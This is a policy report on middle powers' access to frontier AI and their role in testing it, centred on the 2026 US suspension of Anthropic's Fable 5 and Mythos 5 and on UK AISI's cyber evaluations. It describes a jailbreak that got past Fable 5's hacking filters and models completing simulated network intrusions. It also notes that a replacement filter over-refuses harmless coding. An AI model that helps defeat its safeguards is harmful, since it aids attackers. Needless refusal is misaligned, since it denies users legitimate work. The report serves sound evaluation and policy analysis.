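# How middle powers can cooperate on testing frontier AI, verifying agreements about it and keeping access to it

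## Who controls frontier AI, and what other countries need from it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. These models write and repair software, search code for security flaws and answer questions across most professions. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and everyone else uses them on terms that those companies and their governments can change. US allies saw this in June 2026, when the American developer Anthropic suspended its model Fable 5 because of a US government directive.

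The countries with the most reason to worry about this, and some means to act on it, are called middle powers. Here the term means states that have substantial economic, technical or diplomatic influence but do not host leading frontier developers on the scale of the United States or China. Few would dispute that Canada, Japan, Australia, Norway and South Korea qualify, but several other countries are harder to classify.

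### Which countries the label covers

Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026), a news report on a panel at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, defines middle powers in nearly the same way, as countries that do not lead AI development on the American or Chinese scale but play a significant role in technology markets and partnerships. Lists of middle powers vary more than the definitions do, mostly because their compilers add criteria such as income, democracy or friendliness to the EU.

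*How the EU can Lead the Rest of the West*, a paper from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, says Brussels prefers to think of the EU as a big power, not a middle power, because its economy is several times larger than the next one down. The paper calls this misguided and argues that the EU should lead the middle powers as first among equals. For AI, at least, the paper's position is more persuasive. The EU has no group of developers comparable to the American or Chinese ones, so when it acts as a body it belongs with the middle powers.

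Lists of middle powers differ on whether to count France and other EU member states separately. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for grant proposals, names France, Germany and the Netherlands as well as the EU, while other lists include the EU but not its members. In practice, both the bloc and its members can matter. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June 2026 after France had initially opposed taking part, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

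Britain appears on most lists of middle powers, though it has built unusually many AI models for a single country of its size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them, credits the UK with 42 large-scale models and the whole EU with 45. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats the UK as a middle power but notes that it stayed out of a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models.

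Some lists of middle powers leave out India. Astralis omits it but says its list is not fixed, and IEP@BU looks mainly to high-income democracies that already align with the EU. The Gulf states are the hardest case politically. Chatham House counts the United Arab Emirates among signatories that are all "arguably" middle powers, and notes that it is not a democracy. Astralis justifies its funding by the benefits of having more *democratic* countries shape AI, which seems to exclude the Gulf. But the Gulf states have large plans for data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that warns of European decline, lists announced data centres of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, against a projected 21 for all of Europe by 2031. The forecast acknowledges that announced capacity may not all be built.

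Britain, France, India and the two Gulf states all qualify as middle powers under the definition above. Their politics affect whether the others will trust them, but that is separate from whether they have weight. In Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kyle Chan of Brookings instead uses the term "swing countries". It covers states that Washington and Beijing both court, such as Kazakhstan, which has joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The term describes a country's bargaining position but gives little indication of what it can build or test.

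### Using a model and holding one

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Most frontier developers keep the file to themselves and sell access through an API. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and send back an answer. Because the customer never has a copy of the weights, it loses access to the model if the developer ends the service, whether by choice or on a government's order.

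The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, so nobody can withdraw a copy that a hospital in Oslo has already downloaded, though the developer can decline to publish the next version. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than the gap measured in October 2025.

A country that holds a model's weights also needs hardware to run them on. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings observes that the cluster will stay exposed to US jurisdiction even if the models are entirely Japanese. Many near-frontier open-weight models come from China, and some governments will not accept Chinese models inside a power grid. Downloading a model removes the risk that someone will switch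 off the service, but the country still depends on others for chips and updates, and on the original developer being trustworthy.

### How concentrated control is

According to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations ahead of India's AI summit in February 2026, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 "cutting-edge" models while the rest of the world released 13. The commentary cites no source for either figure.

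The 90% figure very probably goes back to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues 500 machines and attributes about 75% of their total performance to the United States and 15% to China. In Epoch AI's presentation of the work, Pilz and Rahman estimate that the catalogue covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but they consider the distribution between countries broadly representative. "Supercomputing" is a loose term here, since the catalogue covers machines for AI. Epoch AI calls the roles of Germany, Japan and France in this field marginal, although all three have long been strong in traditional scientific supercomputing.

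In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), Epoch AI used customs records to work out where AI chips end up. It estimates that 72% of AI compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Their combined 82% does not show a decline from the earlier estimate of 90%, because the earlier method adds up known machines and the newer one follows shipments. China's share is the least certain figure in both estimates. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. By either method, all other countries together have between about a tenth and a fifth of AI compute.

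Counting chips by location may overstate how much computing power middle powers control, since a chip in a Norwegian data centre can belong to an American company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

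The count of 73 models against 13 is harder to trace. The *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the best-known tally, is not the source, since it counted 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European. ECFR may have used Epoch AI's list of large-scale models, which Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) republishes by country, but that is a guess. If so, "cutting-edge" is too strong, because the list includes any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which costs some hundreds of thousands of dollars and is far below the frontier. Our World in Data's version also counts a model with authors in two countries once for each country.

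Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* page lists 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China in 2025. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry cites the same two numbers and counts eight for South Korea. Stanford HAI's full *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and five for South Korea in the same year. The counts evidently vary by edition, and they cannot be treated as an update to ECFR's figure if ECFR used a different list. Both sets of numbers rank the three countries in the same order and show a wide gap between China and South Korea.

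American and Chinese models perform about equally well, but the United States is far ahead in hardware and revenue. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, after the two countries had swapped first place several times. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. For a middle power, then, the most capable closed models come mostly from the United States, and China matters more as a supplier of cheap open-weight models.

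### Testers, defenders and everyone else

"Access to frontier AI" can mean at least three things, and a government that secures one may still lack the others.

Testers need access to a model to judge its risks. They want to know, ideally before launch, what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, examines a model before release, a few British officials can work with it for weeks while British banks, hospitals and network defenders cannot.

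Defenders need a model that is good at finding security flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, so that they can fix their own systems before an attacker with a similar model exploits them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, while the public version, Fable, was more limited. An institution in one of those countries could therefore have Mythos when an ordinary company nearby could not buy it. Permission to use a model for repairs also does not include a right to examine its safeguards or to see the next model early. The US directive came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access.

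Businesses and public services need frontier AI for ordinary work such as drafting, coding, customer service and handling medical records. A country can have this kind of access without having others. In a country outside the fifteen, firms could use Fable while it was on public sale, but power grid operators could not use Mythos to check their software, and the government had no guaranteed role in testing either model.

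The three needs also differ in how well a substitute will meet them. For much ordinary work, a free model that is four months behind may be good enough. The same lag is more serious for defenders, because it gives an attacker with the newer model a head start. For testers, a substitute is almost useless, because they can learn little about the risks of a closed model due in the autumn by examining an open-weight model from the spring. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and say a middle power's strategy should depend on that gap and on the speed of progress.

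Much of the public debate concerns only ordinary use. ECFR considers guaranteed access to frontier models necessary for gaining the economic and strategic benefits of AI. The economist Cristina Caffarra objects less to wanting the latest models than to the idea that Europe should pay "pretty much anything" for them (*'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, 2026). Her objection is strongest where frontier models offer little advantage over other models. It does not easily apply to testing, which aims to learn about a model that others will use whether or not Europe buys it.

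### Evaluating a model and verifying a promise

Evaluation means testing a model, while verification means checking whether a state or company is keeping a commitment about AI. Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Evaluators could set a released model some hacking tasks and record how many it completes, but this would not show them whether a larger model was being trained at an undeclared site. To find that out, inspectors would need evidence about chips, electricity and data centres, and they might never examine a model.

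Some of that evidence comes from ordinary trade records. Epoch AI compared records for 2024–25 and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with chip smuggling. The finding concerns export controls rather than an AI treaty, but treaty verifiers would do similar work. Astralis lists independent evaluators and neutral parties for verification as separate roles for middle powers, and a country with an excellent testing institute may have nobody who can audit a data centre.

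### Why countries consider doing this together

The plainest reason middle powers trail the US and China in AI is money. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for US private investment in AI in 2025, and expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. By comparison, the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large AI data centres, with at most €10 billion of public money from the EU and its member states combined. A single state has less to spend. Brookings concludes that no middle power can match the US or China across all the layers of AI, from chips to applications.

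Pooling resources would not close that gap. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI alone would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funding instruments could supply tens of billions. Testing and defence don't require a country to train its own frontier model. They depend on skilled people and permission to use the models, both of which are scarce, and sharing these among several governments looks more promising than sharing the cost of a data centre. On cyber defence, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

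Middle powers also have reason to cooperate because each has something different to contribute. South Korea makes advanced memory chips and has competitive models of its own. Japan has robotics and decades of factory data, Europe has chipmaking equipment and a continental market, and Britain pioneered the government AI testing institute, which other countries copied. Singapore has brought American and Chinese researchers together on a shared list of safety research priorities. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for middle powers to work together.

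Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives three alternatives to sharing sovereignty with other countries: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the US or China, and hedging by taking AI from several countries. Some governments already mix these approaches. Japan and South Korea, for example, joined the American-led Pax Silica while also funding their own AI models.

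## How access to a frontier model is restricted

Foreign users' access to a closed model depends on the developer, which decides whom to serve, and on the developer's government, which can overrule it. In the spring and summer of 2026, decisions by both Anthropic and the US government kept foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos models, and by July it was hard to tell which restrictions were the company's choice and which were the government's.

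### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but kept it off general sale, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals. It gave access to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own code first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

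The main expansion abroad came two months after the launch. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the programme. The next day Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, which brought the total to around 200. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times. Eight are European: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The other six are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Norway are not on the list, but Anthropic's count of more than 15 countries shows that the list is incomplete, so they may still have partners in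 the programme.

Anthropic admitted organisations rather than countries, and each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access to the model. Some may not have met them before the US government intervened ten days later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June, the day of the Glasswing announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to S&P Global (2026), it called for a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

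A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new order, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

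Within three days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its filters (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

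US export rules define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a ministry in Oslo, a Japanese engineer on a work visa in California and some of Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Those should have included the older Mythos Preview, but Lutnick's letter also referred loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", so it is unclear whether partners still using the preview could keep access.

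After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly restored access on 26 June by exempting Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained the model this way, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Access now depended more on employer than on nationality, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American power company but not at a French one.

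Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back less evenly. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, including foreign ones. A day later it announced that access to both models was back, without specifying for whom. The end of the licence requirement therefore did not automatically restore foreign partners' access to Mythos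 5.

Anthropic also promised US officials expanded access to new models before launch, staff to work alongside government testers and a share of its computing power. The dispute gave the US government, but not its allies, earlier access to Anthropic's next model.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The public learned the government's reasons mainly from current and former officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that amounted to a working cyber weapon, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to reach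 the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If that report is right, the concern was serious, because anyone with a Fable subscription could have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It describes the jailbreak as a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

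These are a company's tests of its own product, but they are specific, and other laboratories could repeat them with the right prompts. The government has offered less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), the department's model-testing body. But Anthropic reports that US CAISI tested the filters from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the technical grounds for a worldwide ban were weak. If a Chinese model could already do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from Canadians also did little to slow attackers.

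The officials still had some reason to be cautious. Nobody had agreed in advance how bad a jailbreak must be before a model is taken off the market, and three days after a launch nobody could know what else users would find. Anthropic has since trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

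Politics probably played a part too. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company sought limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This explanation is uncomfortable for foreign governments, because their hospitals can lose access to a model over a dispute in which those governments have no say.

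### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country, such as machines, programs or technical drawings. US rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick applied these rules through an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That helps explain how an order with worldwide effect could arrive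 three days after a product launch.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

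Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities give that fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. Lutnick did not offer a rationale, though a possible one is that a Chinese agency might buy access through an account in Toronto. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked him what evidence he had and whether he had followed the public-notice process that section 4817 prescribes.

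Remote use of a model probably does not count as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that it does not control remote use of cloud software, because the customer receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to AI, since a user sends a prompt and gets a reply but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

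The department could argue that access alone leaks some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But this would justify controlling only certain outputs, and Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole. Weights fit the rules best, but customers who use a model through an API never receive them.

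The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law would not have been a safer basis than export law for restricting model access, because it has an exemption for "informational materials" that export law lacks.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government can therefore use its legal theory again, though the theory is weak. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary framework.

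### What allies lost and how they reacted

Lutnick sent the letter just before a G7 summit in France. On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would make no exception for G7 members. Axios described how the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

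The order also shut out Australia's security agencies, although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that in November Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called this a mistake and said Australia should have priority. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, also wanted Australia first in line but understood why Washington would be careful with so powerful a tool.

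Britain had a closer relationship with the developer than most countries, but this did not protect its access to Fable 5. UK AISI had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost access at the same time as everyone else.

Allied protests had no clear effect on the outcome. The talks were between Anthropic and US officials, and the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. Lutnick justified both steps by citing Anthropic's safeguards and commitments. An ally that wants a different result next time would need an arrangement with Washington or the developer before an order is issued.

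### Staged release at the government's request

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did this at the government's request and called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

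The request disrupted a company in Seoul or Stockholm less than the Fable order did, because the company lost nothing it was already using. But a request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion could take the Fable order to court, whereas a foreign customer of OpenAI would have struggled to find anything to contest.

By mid-July, such requests were starting to look systematic. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through similar programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak. In the same report, a White House official said that the White House does not give approval for private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House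 is now deciding who gets access*, describes a shift of power from the developers to the government.

The two accounts are compatible. A request is not formally an approval, but a company that has just seen a competitor receive an export-control letter has good reason to treat it as one. Foreign organisations that once had to persuade only Anthropic or OpenAI to give them access may now have to persuade the US government as well.

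### US rules since September

The main new US rule of the autumn covers remote access to advanced chips and servers. BIS issued it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only preapproved entities are exempt. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can,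 which matters to any government that hopes to run models on its own hardware.

The rule loosens the written law on models themselves by formally rescinding the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce, and with it the listed control on model weights. This should not reassure foreign users much, because Lutnick's June letter did not rely on that control. BIS has also claimed authority over remote use of computing power, after years of advising that providing such capacity was not subject to its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority, and the Remote Access Security Act is still only a proposal. Now that BIS has made this claim, a second order against the remote use of a model would look less novel than the first.

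The US administration has also taken milder steps. It reversed its request that developers withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 3 December it announced target dates for external auditors and internal controls at the six technology companies in its voluntary accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. None of these targets covers access for foreign customers.

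### How much a cut-off hurts

The damage from losing access depends first on how much notice users get. Anthropic removed both models on a Friday evening, within hours of the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that switching to another model may require fresh checks on data handling, customer commitments and sector rules. A hospital cannot do that in an evening, but with a month's warning it could test a replacement and switch without interrupting its work.

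The availability of substitutes matters as much. In June, most users could still do much of the same work with Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Cyber defenders were worse off without Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Switching to another American developer protects a country less than it seems to, because the US government can restrict access to that developer's models too. In the last days of June, nearly all foreign customers could not use the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. An open-weight model that a country already holds does not carry that risk, though it may be less capable.

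The harm also depends on how deeply a country has built the model into its services. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, except those whose software switches to the newest model automatically. The June 2026 interruption was therefore a mild test. It also lasted less than three weeks and affected only two new models, while the older ones kept running. An order against all of a developer's models, after a year of use in tax offices and emergency call centres, would do far more harm.

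Governments can measure some of this exposure before access is restricted, but listing their own contracts with AI developers will not be enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows can also call a restricted model. A tax office that buys its software from a domestic supplier may not know which American model the software uses.

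## How government testers work and how they obtain access

Developers test their own models before launch, but they have a product to sell, so governments have good reason to check the results. Outside the United States and China, governments mostly depend on the developer's consent to examine a frontier model before launch. Britain has relied on consent since 2023. The EU has had the power to demand access since August 2026, though that power has gaps.

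### A British evaluation from start to finish

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described its new institute, now UK AISI, as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The institute studies several risks, including AI's ability to persuade people, but its published cyber tests are the clearest example of how an evaluation works.

An evaluation starts when testers request access to an unreleased model. They usually want more access than a customer gets. A model sold to the public often refuses to write an attack, and separate filters, called classifiers, block many requests that the model itself would answer. A tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the skill. Testers therefore want a version that doesn't refuse, and they want the developer to switch off the filters.

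To test a model's safeguards, government testers need the filters switched on and some knowledge of how those filters work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and US CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of the design, known weaknesses and the scores that the classifiers assign. But testers have had less generous access in terms of time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

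The simplest cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" exercises. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring needs little judgement, because the model either produces the flag or does not. UK AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. For one set of tasks, it also records how long a human expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks in that set and used expert estimates for the rest.

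Because a model cannot attack a network just by writing text, testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to it. They also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, because a model allowed to work for longer often gets further. Since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, UK AISI usually repeats a test five or ten times.

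Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Getting from first reconnaissance to full control requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

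The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap at least that wide would turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery, gives better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers who see only one early version of a model can therefore underestimate the capabilities users eventually get.

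Both networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no human defenders, they lack common security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network and instructions to attack. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the same evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The April results do not support that description, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, the only one of the two networks that resembled infrastructure.

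UK AISI also uses the human completion times to track progress. For each model, it estimates the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was a task that takes an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend.

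By that point the test was too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. A test that a model always passes can't show how much better the next model is. The institute is now building harder networks with active defences. A government testing body therefore has to keep paying for new tests, even if it already has good ones.

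UK AISI publishes summaries of its results, sometimes within a week of a model's announcement. Its measurements also help the government to prepare, and developers can use its findings to repair their safeguards. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting themselves. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had used its early access to Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance. But UK AISI cannot stop a launch, so if it finds something alarming, it has to persuade the developer to act.

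### What deeper access reveals

Outside testers usually get too little access to be confident in their results, according to Charnock and colleagues. They propose three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to examine it.

A tester without early access has to use the released product as a customer does. Its filters hide some of what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests keep samples small. By the time the tester finds a dangerous ability, criminals may have found it too.

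Access Level 1 (AL1) lets testers send requests to the model before launch and read its replies, without seeing its internal workings. They also get a version without refusal training, earlier versions saved during training, the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch filters off. The developer describes the safeguards, the broad subjects covered in training and the standing instructions the model will receive. With this access, testers can find obvious weaknesses and tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, but they can't rule out rare failures because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests.

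AL2 makes those rare failures easier to find because the developer gives testers log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Testers can multiply the underlying probabilities to get the chance of a whole reply. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous reply. A tester who collects 10,000 replies still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that reply directly, but only if someone has thought to check for it.

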